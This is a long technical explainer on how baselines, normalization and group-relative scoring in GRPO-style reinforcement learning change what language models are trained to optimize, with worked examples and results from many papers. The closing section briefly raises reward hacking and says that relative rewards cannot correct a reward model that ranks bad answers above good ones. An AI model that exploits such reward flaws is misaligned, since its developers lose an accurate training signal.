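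Accuracy also hides changes that cancel out. With 10 percent of labels swapped, the smaller model picked a different winner than the model trained on clean labels in about 11 percent of test pairs. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, roughly 6 percent of pairs must have changed from right to wrong and 5 percent from wrong to right. The model also relied more on superficial features as the labels got worse. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30 percent swapped.

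Errors did the most harm in close pairs. Swapping the labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping them on the 30 percent with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. This is worrying because forced choices are also least stable in close pairs.

Wu then used the corrupted reward models to select the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and measured the quality of the selected answers with a reward model trained on clean labels. The benefit of selection shrank as corruption increased and vanished when half the labels were wrong, as expected, since such labels contain no information. Yet the corrupted model's own scores for the selected answers kept rising as the number of candidates grew. Even random scores would show this rise, because the highest of 64 numbers tends to be larger than the highest of 4. A developer therefore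 cannot take it as evidence that the answers are improving. Wu could detect even 10 percent corruption with statistical tests across several trained models, but those tests need either repeated training runs or a reference model known to be clean, and developers rarely have such a model.

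## What do baselines and normalization remove from the reward during training?

The training algorithm is the last stage, after judging and reward modeling, at which a reward can lose its zero point or its unit. Losing the zero point does no harm when a policy trains on a given set of prompts, but losing the unit can change what the policy learns.

### Why the zero point drops out

Most training algorithms for language models follow the *policy gradient*, the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters $\theta$ raises the average reward fastest. For one prompt $x$ it is

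$$\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)=\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The last step holds because $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. The algorithm can therefore sample an answer, find the change in parameters that makes this answer more probable, and multiply that change by the reward.

A *baseline* $b(x)$ is a number that the algorithm subtracts from the reward first. If it does not depend on the sampled answer, its average effect on the update is

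$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=b(x)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b(x)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

The probabilities of all answers sum to one whatever the parameters are, so pushing them all up by the same amount has no effect. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the same proof for each token (a word or part of a word) that a language model writes.

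In the example from the start, prompt A has answers worth 8 and 7, and prompt B has answers worth 2 and 1. Suppose the policy picks each answer half the time, and its only parameter is the log odds of the better one. Then $\nabla\log\pi$ is 0.5 for the better answer and −0.5 for the other. On prompt A, the raw rewards give an update of $+4$ or $-3.5$, depending on which answer the policy samples, and the average is $+0.25$. On prompt B, the update is $+1$ or $-0.5$, and the average is again $+0.25$. If the algorithm subtracts each prompt's mean reward, the update is $+0.25$ every time on both prompts, so the baseline removes noise without changing the average.

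Training on one prompt therefore does not depend on the constant that Bradley-Terry leaves undetermined. However, the proof only covers a constant added once per answer, not one added per token. A bonus of 0.01 per token would favour long answers, for the same reason that a bonus per step could keep the delivery vehicle driving back and forth.

GRPO's baseline breaks the condition slightly, because the group's mean includes the answer that the algorithm is scoring. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that the damage is trivial. If $b_i$ is the mean reward of the other $G-1$ answers, which is a valid baseline, then

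$$r_i-\bar r=\frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i-b_i).$$

With eight answers, the average update points in the right direction but is 12.5 percent too short. A slightly higher learning rate makes up the difference.

### Why the unit still matters

In the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, multiplying all rewards by a positive number $c$ has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $c$. A $\beta$ that works with one reward model may therefore be far too strict or too loose with another, and the right value can depend on who did the judging. In the earlier example, careful judges gave two answers a Bradley-Terry gap of 2, and judges with twice the noise gave them a gap of 1. If the reference policy picks each answer half the time and $\beta=1$, the optimal policy picks the better one 88 percent of the time under the first reward model and 73 percent under the second. Halving $\beta$ for the second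 would raise its figure to 88 percent.

Liu and colleagues drop the KL penalty when a program checks the answers, because the checks stay reliable however far the policy moves. Without the penalty, multiplying all the rewards by the same factor only changes the size of each step, much as changing the learning rate would. Using different factors for different prompts also changes how much each prompt influences training, because all the prompts share one network.

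### Clipping and PopArt

The problem of reward units arose in reinforcement learning for video games long before GRPO. DQN, DeepMind's 2015 system, learned many Atari games with a single set of training settings, although a point in one game could be worth a thousand in another. Its designers clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. This is harmless in Pong, where no reward is larger. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost up to 1,600, but clipping turns both into 1, which changes the agent's goal from scoring many points to scoring often. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) reports that the agent trained with clipping valued ghosts no more than pellets.

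Their alternative, PopArt, keeps a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the values the network is trained to predict, and trains the network on $(Y-\mu)/\sigma$ instead of $Y$. Whenever $\mu$ and $\sigma$ change, PopArt adjusts the last layer so that the predictions in points stay exactly the same. If the network predicts 5 when $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$, and the statistics move to $\mu=3$ and $\sigma=4$, the normalized prediction becomes 0.5, which converts back to $4\times0.5+3=5$.

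With PopArt, the agent learned to hunt ghosts. It did at least as well as the clipped agent in 32 of 57 games. The typical size of its updates varied between games by a factor of under 100, compared with almost 10,000 with clipping and over a million with raw rewards. Learning from the true reward did not always produce a higher score, though. In Time Pilot, the PopArt agent went straight for a valuable mothership, while the clipped agent shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to both agents giving little weight to rewards more than a dozen or so seconds away.

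PopArt uses one scale for a whole game, so a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man is still worth many pellets wherever it appears. Using a separate scale for each situation within the game would have lost this relative value.

### Dividing by the group's spread

GRPO does use a separate unit for each prompt. For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},\qquad \bar r=\frac1G\sum_j r_j,\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac1G\sum_j(r_j-\bar r)^2}.$$

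Consider two groups of four:

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.81, 0.82, 0.83 | 0.815 | 0.011 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.224 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

The second group's rewards are twenty times as spread out as the first's, but the advantages do not reflect this. Subtracting the mean also removes the difference in means, but by the baseline proof this does not change the expected gradient.

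The lost spread matters when improving the policy on one prompt makes it worse on another. Suppose a small change to the network would raise the average reward on the first prompt by 0.01 and lower it on the second by 0.1. In the original units, this is a net loss of 0.09. GRPO in effect divides each change by its group's standard deviation, which gives $0.01/0.011-0.1/0.224$, or about $+0.45$, so training makes the change. Whitfill and Slocum asked people for amounts of money to obtain a unit that holds across prompts, and training on such rewards with GRPO discards that unit.

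The same substitution affects a KL penalty. In large groups, dividing a prompt's rewards by $s$ effectively multiplies $\beta$ by $s$ for that prompt. The penalty is then twenty times weaker for the first group than for the second, although moving away from the reference policy can raise the reward far less in the first.

### Easy and hard prompts

When a program marks answers right or wrong, the standard deviation of the rewards depends only on how often the policy succeeds. If it succeeds with probability $p$, the standard deviation in a large group is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.5 at $p=0.5$ and 0.22 at $p=0.05$ or $0.95$. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the policy, which Liu and colleagues call a *difficulty bias*. They recommend dropping this division, in a variant they named Dr. GRPO.

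Bay and Yearick find that GRPO maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, where $p$ is the success rate, instead of the average of $p$ itself. A small increase in $p$ is weighted by the derivative, $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so a small gain from 5 percent counts 2.3 times as much as the same gain from 50 percent.

However, prompts that the policy almost always or almost never answers correctly do not dominate training, because the policy learns from the contrast between right and wrong answers and rarely produces both for these prompts. In Bay and Yearick's simplest model, a prompt with a 5 percent success rate influences the policy 19 percent as much as a prompt with a 50 percent rate if the algorithm only subtracts the mean, and 44 percent as much if it also divides by the standard deviation. They applied their formulas to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems, using the success rates of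 an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With very large groups of answers per problem, the division would raise the share of total influence that comes from problems with success rates below 10 or above 90 percent from 13.9 to 24.7 percent. In a simulation with eight answers per problem, the share rose only from 14.3 to 17.0 percent.

The extra weight may help. In the same simulation, the hardest quarter of the problems reached an average success rate of 99 percent with the division and 88 percent without it. But each simulated problem had its own single parameter, so improving on one could not worsen performance on another. Dividing by a number no greater than 0.5 also makes every step at least twice as large, which may explain some of the gap.

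Cheng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization*, highlight the individual advantages, which are $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for a right answer and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for a wrong one, where $p$ is the fraction of answers that are right. If one answer in eight is right, it gets $+2.65$ and each of the others gets $-0.38$. If seven in eight are right, each right answer gets $+0.38$. Every right answer had a reward of 1, so a higher advantage among them reflects only how rare success was on that prompt.

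If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group has no effect on the policy. Subtracting the mean causes this, so dropping the division by the standard deviation does not help. For a group of $G$ answers, each right with probability $p$, this happens with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. For groups of eight, that is under 1 percent at $p=0.5$ but 66 percent at $p=0.05$. Bay and Yearick calculate that 44 percent of groups of eight would have no effect on Big-Math. With groups of 64 the figure would still be 17 percent, because the model always fails some problems and always solves others. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards these groups and samples others to replace them.

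### Amplified noise

A learned reward model rarely gives several answers the same score, so a group of answers rarely provides no training signal. Dividing by the group's standard deviation creates a different problem. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models each score as $r_i=f_i+\varepsilon_i$, where $f_i$ is the answer's true value and $\varepsilon_i$ is an error with variance $\tau^2$. GRPO then divides by roughly $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(f)+\tau^2}$.

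Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the true values in a group have a standard deviation of 0.3, they account for 90 percent of the variance in the scores. If the answers are nearly equal, and their true values have a standard deviation of 0.01, those values account for only 1 percent, and the ranking is almost pure chance. GRPO gives both groups advantages of the same size. If it only subtracted the mean, the second group's advantages would be about a third as large as the first's. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves more generally that, for a given amount of noise, the squared error of the normalized update has a lower bound inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards.

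Li and colleagues tested the effect of the division by training Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 real chat prompts, with scores from a learned reward model. The experiment was an ablation for DARLING, their method for rewarding answers that are both good and different from one another. The table compares ordinary GRPO with and without the division.

| | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | 48.7% | 52.6% |
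| Arena-Hard win rate, creative writing | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| Distinct answers per prompt, NoveltyBench | 2.08 | 2.28 |

On competition mathematics, where a program checks the final answer, the division made little difference.

The noise explanation predicts this result, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of noise. The mathematics runs used other models and tasks as well as exact rewards. Dropping the division also changes the size of the updates and their weight relative to the KL penalty, and either change could have helped. On Arena-Hard, the uncertainty intervals of the two versions overlap slightly. When Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with DARLING's own reward, the creative writing score fell by 0.9 points without the division, while the AlpacaEval score rose by 3.5.

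Dividing by the standard deviation can also cause problems when rewards are exact. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) removed the division from a version of the algorithm that normalizes over a whole batch of prompts. On easy mathematics problems, the policy soon got nearly everything right, so the standard deviation shrank and the division made the updates so large that training became unstable. Removing the division fixed this. On hard problems, the rewards stayed varied and removing it made little difference.

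### The case for keeping the division

Large training projects have found that the choice of normalization matters less than the criticism suggests. Mistral's report on its reasoning model, *Magistral* (2025), compared normalizing by group, normalizing by minibatch and not normalizing, and found no significant difference in performance. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found the same for a similar set of options.

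There is also a theoretical argument for the division. Ge and Liang (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, show that it acts as an adaptive step size and prove that, under mild conditions, it makes training converge faster than the plain policy gradient. They add that the speedup depends on prompts differing from one another, and they found no clear difference between the normalization schemes in their tests on 7-billion-parameter models.

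Dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation sometimes does damage. *GDPO* (2026) trained a small Qwen model to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for the required format. Before training, 5 percent of its outputs had the right format. This rose to 76 percent with ordinary GRPO but fell to zero without the division. The accuracy of the calls was nearly the same (30.2 percent with the division and 29.3 percent without).

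A popular compromise subtracts the mean of each group but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. *REINFORCE++* (2025) popularized batch-wide normalization, and both Mistral and *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* adopted a form of it. If a batch consisted of the two groups of four above, the centred rewards would have a joint standard deviation of 0.158. The best answer in the first group would get an advantage of 0.09 and the best in the second 1.90, so the twentyfold difference remains. The updates still have a predictable overall size, which is the main practical reason to normalize. Multiplying every reward in the batch by ten doesn't change the advantages, but multiplying only one prompt's rewards does, so the method only makes sense if the reward model's unit is roughly the same from prompt to prompt.

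### Forecasts pushed towards certainty

Forecasting differs from the examples so far, in which the division changed how much each prompt counts but, at least in large groups, did not change the best answer to it. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to search for evidence and then state the probabilities of future events. Its reward was a *proper scoring rule*, a formula that gives the highest expected score to a forecaster who reports the true probabilities.

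Suppose the chance of rain is 80 percent and a group of forecasts for the same day varies a little around 80 percent. Each forecast's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to that day's weather. If it rains, the scores differ little, because $\ln p$ has a slope of 1.25 at $p=0.8$. If it stays dry, they differ four times as much, because $\ln(1-p)$ has a slope of −5 there. GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, so a dry day counts for a quarter of what it should relative to a rainy day. The policy therefore learns as if the odds of rain were 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, a probability of 94 percent. As its forecasts approach 94 percent, the ratio between the two spreads grows, which pushes the forecasts further towards certainty.

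Ye and colleagues prove the general result that, in large groups, the division replaces the true probability $q_k$ of outcome $k$ with a target proportional to $q_k/s_k$, where $s_k$ is the spread of the scores if $k$ happens. Subtracting the mean does not have this effect. In their experiments, the division made the stated probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the most likely outcome was the right one, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) had already traced overconfident predictions to the same division. Ye and colleagues report that with more than two outcomes, the division can also make forecasts too cautious or shift probability between outcomes.

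### A bias that the division does not remove

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes another effect of difficulty, which arises because groups whose answers all receive the same reward contribute nothing to training. Suppose the policy succeeds on a prompt 10 percent of the time and writes eight answers. In 43 percent of groups, all eight are wrong. The remaining groups have an average success rate of 17.6 percent, so their baseline is too high and undervalues the answers. On easy prompts, the baseline is too low.

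Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this does not contradict the baseline proof. The title's claim holds only for groups that produce an update. Groups that produce no update err in the opposite direction, and the mean-centred advantage is unbiased over all groups.

They also prove that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the bias. If the policy succeeds 5 percent of the time, a right answer in a very large group would have a normalized advantage of $\sqrt{0.95/0.05}$, or 4.36. In a group of eight, the advantage is at most $\sqrt7$, or 2.65, which occurs when the other seven answers are wrong. Whether this is a fault depends on what the algorithm should optimize, because the 4.36 already includes the extra weight on hard prompts that Liu and colleagues object to, and small groups reduce that weight.

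The proposed correction keeps a running estimate $C$ of the policy's success rate across recent batches. If a group's success rate is $\hat p$, the method multiplies each advantage by a constant times $e^{|\hat p-C|}$ or $e^{-|\hat p-C|}$. Right answers get the larger factor and wrong answers the smaller one on prompts that are harder than usual, and the reverse holds on easier prompts. For example, if $C=0.5$ and only one answer in a group of eight is right, that answer's advantage grows by 45 percent and the wrong answers' advantages shrink in size by 31 percent, not counting the constant. The advantage therefore depends on a reference point shared by all prompts as well as on the group's own results.

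Adding the correction to GRPO raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5 to 48.7 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 49.6 to 52.5 for an 8-billion-parameter one. A fixed value of 0.4 for $C$ already raised the smaller model's score to 48.1, so most of its gain did not need the running estimate. Encouraging rare successes and punishing rare failures therefore helped on these tasks. The results are weaker evidence that the statistical bias had held GRPO back, because the same changes might have helped an unbiased method too.

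### Compared with range and divisive normalization

GRPO's formula resembles formulas that psychologists and neuroscientists fitted to data from people and monkeys, but the formulas do not all discard the same information. The table applies three of them to the two groups of four. It uses the simplest form of divisive normalization, which divides each reward by the group's sum.

| Rewards | GRPO | Range normalization | Divisive normalization |
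|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.81, 0.82, 0.83 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 | 0.245, 0.248, 0.252, 0.255 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 |

GRPO and range normalization treat the two groups alike. Divisive normalization preserves how close 0.80 and 0.83 are relative to their distance from zero, but it needs a true zero point, which rewards learned from comparisons don't have.

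GRPO and range normalization respond differently to the other answers in a group. If a fifth answer with a reward of 0.8 joins the second group, the range stays the same, so the answer with a reward of 0.6 keeps its range-normalized value of 0.67. But its GRPO advantage drops from 0.45 to 0.17 because the mean rises.

All three formulas apply one shift and one positive factor to a whole group. GRPO would therefore produce the same advantages from scores that a judge had already range-normalized or divisively normalized within each group as from the undistorted scores. The same is true if an arbitrary anchor multiplies all of a judge's scores for one prompt by 1.5. Dividing therefore makes sense when the unit varies between prompts only because of the judge's habits. If the unit is trustworthy, dividing removes real differences between prompts in how much is at stake.

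GRPO implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, much like the saturation constant in divisive normalization. This constant is normally too small to matter. If it were 0.1, the best answer would get an advantage of 0.13 in the first group and 0.93 in the second. Groups with a spread well below 0.1 would have little influence, while groups with a much larger spread would have about the same influence as now. The developer would have to choose the constant in the reward model's units, for example to match the size of its typical errors.

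## What is optimized when answers are scored against each other?

The proof that subtracting a baseline does no harm assumes that an answer's reward depends on that answer alone, but many newer rewards also depend on the other answers in its group. DARLING (Li and colleagues) multiplies each answer's quality by the share of its groupmates that differ from it in meaning. Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues (2025) lower the reward of answers that are common in their group (*Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*). Other methods reward an answer for each groupmate it beats in a pairwise comparison. Developers often train on such rewards with GRPO, which compares the answers a second time by subtracting the group's mean reward.

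The diversity rewards address a loss of variety during training. In the chat experiment by Li and colleagues, GRPO training on quality alone cut the number of distinct answers per prompt from 5.28 to 2.08.

### Why the baseline proof fails

Suppose a group has two answers, and each gets a bonus of 1 if they differ. When the second answer changes from a copy of the first to something new, both rewards rise by 1, and so does their mean. Subtracting the mean then removes the whole bonus. A valid baseline must not depend on the answer it is applied to, but here each answer affects the other's reward and therefore the mean.

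Anschel and colleagues argue that group-dependent rewards leave the policy gradient unbiased because the reward formula does not contain the policy's parameters. That reason is enough if the algorithm credits each answer with the whole group's reward and subtracts a baseline that the answer cannot affect, but GRPO does neither.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, work out what GRPO optimizes instead. For a group of $G$ answers, they define two quantities:

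$$\text{own}(y)=\mathbb{E}[r_1\mid y_1=y],\qquad \text{ext}(y)=\sum_{j=2}^{G}\mathbb{E}[r_j\mid y_1=y].$$

The first is the expected reward of answer $y$. The second is the expected total reward of the other answers in the group when $y$ is included. For ordinary rewards, the second is a constant.

If the goal is to raise the group's average reward $J$, the policy gradient multiplies each answer's $\nabla\log\pi$ by the total reward of the group. Given that one answer is $y$, the expected total is $\text{own}(y)+\text{ext}(y)$, so

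$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{own}(y)+\text{ext}(y))\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big].$$

Apart from a constant factor, GRPO without the division by the standard deviation multiplies $\nabla\log\pi$ by the answer's reward minus the average reward of its groupmates. That average has the expected value $\text{ext}(y)/(G-1)$. The expected GRPO update is therefore proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\text{own}(y)-\frac{1}{G-1}\,\text{ext}(y)\Big)\nabla\log\pi(y)\Big].$$

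An answer's effect on the rewards of the other answers in its group has a weight of $+1$ in the true gradient and $-1/(G-1)$ in GRPO. The weight would be zero with a baseline from outside the group, such as the average reward on other prompts.

GRPO updates the model as if each answer were a player whose payoff is its own reward minus the average reward of the other answers in its group. These payoffs sum to zero, so Gao and colleagues call the game a zero-sum tournament. A player can increase its payoff by raising its own reward or by lowering the others' rewards.

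### How much of a diversity bonus survives

Let each answer's bonus be the share of its groupmates that differ from it, and let $\Phi(y)$ be the bonus that answer $y$ can expect. The answer also affects each of its $G-1$ groupmates' bonuses, but only by $1/(G-1)$ of the difference between them, so its total effect on them is another $\Phi(y)$, apart from a constant. The true gradient gives $\Phi$ a weight of 2, and GRPO gives it a weight of $1-1/(G-1)$. The fraction that survives is

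$$\frac{G-2}{2(G-1)},$$

which is 0 for groups of two, 1/3 for groups of four and 3/7 for groups of eight. It never reaches one half, however large the group.

A developer can compensate by tripling the bonus in groups of four or multiplying it by 7/3 in groups of eight, but no multiplier helps in groups of two. Retuning also fails in general for rewards that multiply quality by difference, because the better of two answers gets a larger bonus for the same difference between them. Such rewards are still in use. *Creative Priming* (2026), for example, uses two of them in GRPO training for comparison.

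Suppose the reward is $q(1+2d)$, where $q$ is an answer's quality and $d$ is 1 if the two answers in a group differ and 0 if they coincide. If both answers have quality 0.8, they get 2.4 each when they differ and 0.8 each when they coincide. In both cases each reward equals the group's mean, so every advantage is zero and training does not reinforce the more useful pair. If the qualities are 0.9 and 0.7, the advantages are ±0.3 when the answers differ and ±0.1 when they coincide. The bonus then only strengthens the push towards the better answer, and it does so most when the group is diverse.

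### Crediting an answer with its effect on the group

The correction that Gao and colleagues propose, Team-GRPO, uses the advantage

$$A_k=R(\mathcal{G})-\frac{G}{G-1}\,R(\mathcal{G}\setminus\{y_k\}),$$

where $R(\mathcal{G})$ is the group's total reward and $R(\mathcal{G}\setminus\{y_k\})$ is the total after removing answer $k$ and recalculating the others' rewards. The second term does not depend on answer $k$, so it is a valid baseline. For three answers, two of them alike, with the share of differing groupmates as the only reward, the total is 2. Without the unusual answer the total would be 0, and without one of the copies it would still be 2. The unusual answer's advantage is $2-0=2$, and each copy's is $2-1.5\times2=-1$.

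Rescoring a group with one answer removed takes no extra calls to a reward model if the reward uses pairwise distances that the developer has already calculated. In a group of two, removing one answer leaves nothing to compare the other with, so Team-GRPO instead subtracts an estimate of the pair's total reward from the sum of the two rewards.

In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained a model to sample from a stated distribution. For a coin that should have a 0.5 percent chance of heads, a small Qwen model initially gave heads a 67.8 percent chance. Giving the whole group of answers one shared score would make every advantage zero, so they gave each answer its own reward, equal to twice the gap between its target probability and its frequency among the other answers. Training on this reward lowered the chance of heads to 4.1 percent. They prove that subtracting the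 group's mean still adds a push towards fewer outcomes, with weight $1/G$, where $G$ is the group size. In groups of 64, the resulting shift is at most 1.6 percentage points.

*Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) scores many subsets of the sampled answers and gives each answer the average advantage of the subsets that contain it. This gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient, but it requires more answers than a subset holds, so it cannot compare pairs when the policy writes only two answers.

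### Matching a range of opinions

Gao and colleagues tested their theory on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the answers of people in many countries. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer as a randomly chosen adult from a given country. The reward was

$$r=2t(y)-(\text{share of groupmates giving the same answer}),$$

where $t(y)$ is the share of the country's respondents who gave answer $y$. The group's average reward is highest when the model's answers match the survey.

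Suppose a country splits 60 to 40 on a question and the group has two answers. If both are the majority answer, each gets $1.2-1=0.2$, and if both are the minority answer, each gets $0.8-1=-0.2$. The advantages are zero in both cases because the two answers score the same. If the answers differ, the rewards are 1.2 and 0.8, and the advantages are +0.2 for the majority answer and −0.2 for the minority answer. So only groups with differing answers affect the policy, and they always push it towards the majority answer.

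The table shows where their formula predicts training would end for this 60–40 split, and the error they measured on 510 unseen questions after 200 training steps. The error is the squared distance between the model's answer probabilities and the survey's.

| Training | Predicted majority share | Measured error |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.197 |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 100% | 0.491 |
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 80% | 0.181 |
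| GRPO, groups of 8 | 73% | 0.179 |
| Baseline from outside the group | 70% | 0.131 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of 2 | 60% | 0.081 |

GRPO with groups of two made the model much worse than no training. On 97 percent of the test items, at least 90 percent of its samples gave the same answer. Dividing by the standard deviation did not help (0.508). The measured errors are averages over many questions, so they need not match the 60–40 example exactly. Before training, Gao and colleagues predicted how concentrated the samples would be on the most common answer, and across 13 configurations their predictions had a correlation of 0.995 with the measured values. This is strong evidence that the tournament caused the collapse, rather than some accident of training.

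### Open-ended answers

Gao and colleagues' second test was NoveltyBench, which collects ten answers to each open-ended prompt and counts how many are distinct. Its utility score adds up the quality of the answers that are new. They trained the same model on 4,000 real chat prompts for 150 steps, with a reward of quality times $(1+2D)$, where $D$ is an answer's average distance from the other answers in its group. They averaged the results over three training runs.

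| | Distinct answers | Utility | Quality of first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.33 | 4.01 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 2.65 | 3.44 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of 2 | 4.56 | 4.61 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 3.51 | 4.12 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of 8 | 4.55 | 4.68 | 8.70 |

When asked for a random prime between 1 and 50, the GRPO model trained with groups of two produced 23 in seven of ten attempts, while the Team-GRPO model produced six different primes. Raising the weight on diversity from 0.25 to 2 made GRPO's answers more alike, as the example with qualities 0.9 and 0.7 suggests. GRPO would still be better for someone who wants only one answer, because its first answers scored higher.

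The damage is sometimes smaller. Li and colleagues trained DARLING with mean-centred GRPO in groups of eight, and their model gave 5.49 distinct answers per prompt, slightly more than before training. Gao and colleagues calculate that, in three small examples where the reward multiplies quality by difference, GRPO with groups of eight would reach 70 to 96 percent of Team-GRPO's group reward.

Anschel and colleagues also greatly increased diversity. They asked a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model 500 times to name a city, a celebrity or another item from one of ten categories. It named an average of 24 different items per category before training and 147 afterwards. Their training reward counts all valid answers as equally good, so no difference in quality offsets the bonus, and even a weakened bonus should favour an even spread of answers.

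GRPO can also reduce diversity when the reward does not depend on the group. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a controlled test in which three answers were equally correct and equally likely at the start, yet the policy ended up giving only one. That answer became slightly more common by chance, so it appeared in more samples and received more reinforcement. Correcting the tournament would not remove this cause of lost diversity.

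### Win rates within the group

Competition is the whole point when the reward is a win rate. If each answer meets every groupmate and a tie counts as half a win, a group of $G$ answers shares $G(G-1)/2$ wins. Dividing each answer's wins by its $G-1$ comparisons gives an average win rate of

$$\frac1G\cdot\frac{G(G-1)/2}{G-1}=\frac12.$$

When a reliable judge compares three answers worth 2, 1 and 0 with each other, their win rates are 1, 0.5 and 0. If the policy later writes answers worth 9, 8 and 7, they get the same win rates. The average reward therefore stays flat whether the policy improves from the first group to the second or declines from the second to the first.

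When one answer wins more, the others in its group win less, so $\text{ext}(y)$ is a constant minus $\text{own}(y)$, and the true gradient of the group's average is zero. The policy can still improve because GRPO gives $\text{ext}$ a negative weight. The resulting update is $G/(G-1)$ times the one from $\text{own}(y)$ alone, and it moves the policy towards answers that beat the current policy. Gao and colleagues therefore consider the tournament harmless here. Team-GRPO would be the wrong choice, because nothing can raise the group's average.

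Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) give a reason to train this way in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their method has a policy play against itself, rewarding it for beating its own samples. They prove that the average of the policies during training approaches a mix that no other policy beats more than half the time. For a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, that mix chooses each option a third of the time. In their tests on such cycles, training with a fitted reward model typically settled on a single option. If one reward explains all the preferences, both approaches have the same optimum. They tested the method on small choice problems and simulated robots, not on language models.

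Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, applied within-group competition to a language model that plans trips with the help of software tools. They argue that scores for single answers become useless as the policy improves, because the answers all score between about 0.8 and 0.9 and the judge's noise is as large as the differences. ArenaRL ranks the group's answers through pairwise comparisons and gives each the reward

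$$r_i=1-\frac{\text{rank}_i}{G-1},$$

where the best answer has rank 0. The average is again always one half. The spread is constant too, so after GRPO's division the best of eight answers always gets an advantage of 1.53, whether it is far ahead or barely distinguishable from the rest.

The researchers compared the model's plans with stored plans from strong commercial models. The win rate rose from 16.4 to 41.8 percent with ArenaRL and stayed at 16.4 percent with GRPO on single-answer scores. But besides the use of rankings, the two training runs also differed in what the judge saw. ArenaRL's judge assessed the reasoning and tool use as well as the final answer, while the judge for ordinary GRPO saw only the final answer.

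### Fixed and moving opponents

Training can also compare each sampled answer with a fixed reference answer to the same prompt, as *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) does. The reward then doesn't depend on the other sampled answers, so the baseline proof holds again, and the average reward shows whether the policy is improving relative to the reference.

A fixed opponent stops being informative once the policy beats it every time. It also works poorly when preferences form a cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a policy trained only against rock learns to play paper every time, which loses to scissors.

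Some methods compare each answer with a single opponent drawn from the current policy. *Writing-Zero* (2025) uses a random member of the group, while *RRC* (2026) uses the answer that the policy produces by always choosing the most probable next token. RRC's opponent does not depend on the sampled answers, so the baseline proof holds within each update. But the opponent improves along with the policy, so the average reward still cannot measure progress across training. Using one opponent also loses detail about the other answers. When Zhang and colleagues ranked groups of eight travel plans only by comparing each plan with a single opponent from the current policy, the trained model's win rate was 27.8 percent, against 32.9 percent when they compared every plan with every other.

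A developer can train a policy against opponents that change during training and measure its progress against stored answers, as Zhang and colleagues did. Once the policy beats nearly all the stored answers, the developer needs stronger ones. Win rates from before and after the switch are not directly comparable, but the developer can relate them by comparing the old stored answers with the new ones.

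## Does making rewards relative prevent reward hacking?

Methods that make rewards relative subtract a reference, such as the score of a stored answer. They often also rescale the result, or bound it so that raising an already very high score adds almost no reward. These changes affect training differently, but none of them can correct a reward model that ranks a bad answer above a good one.

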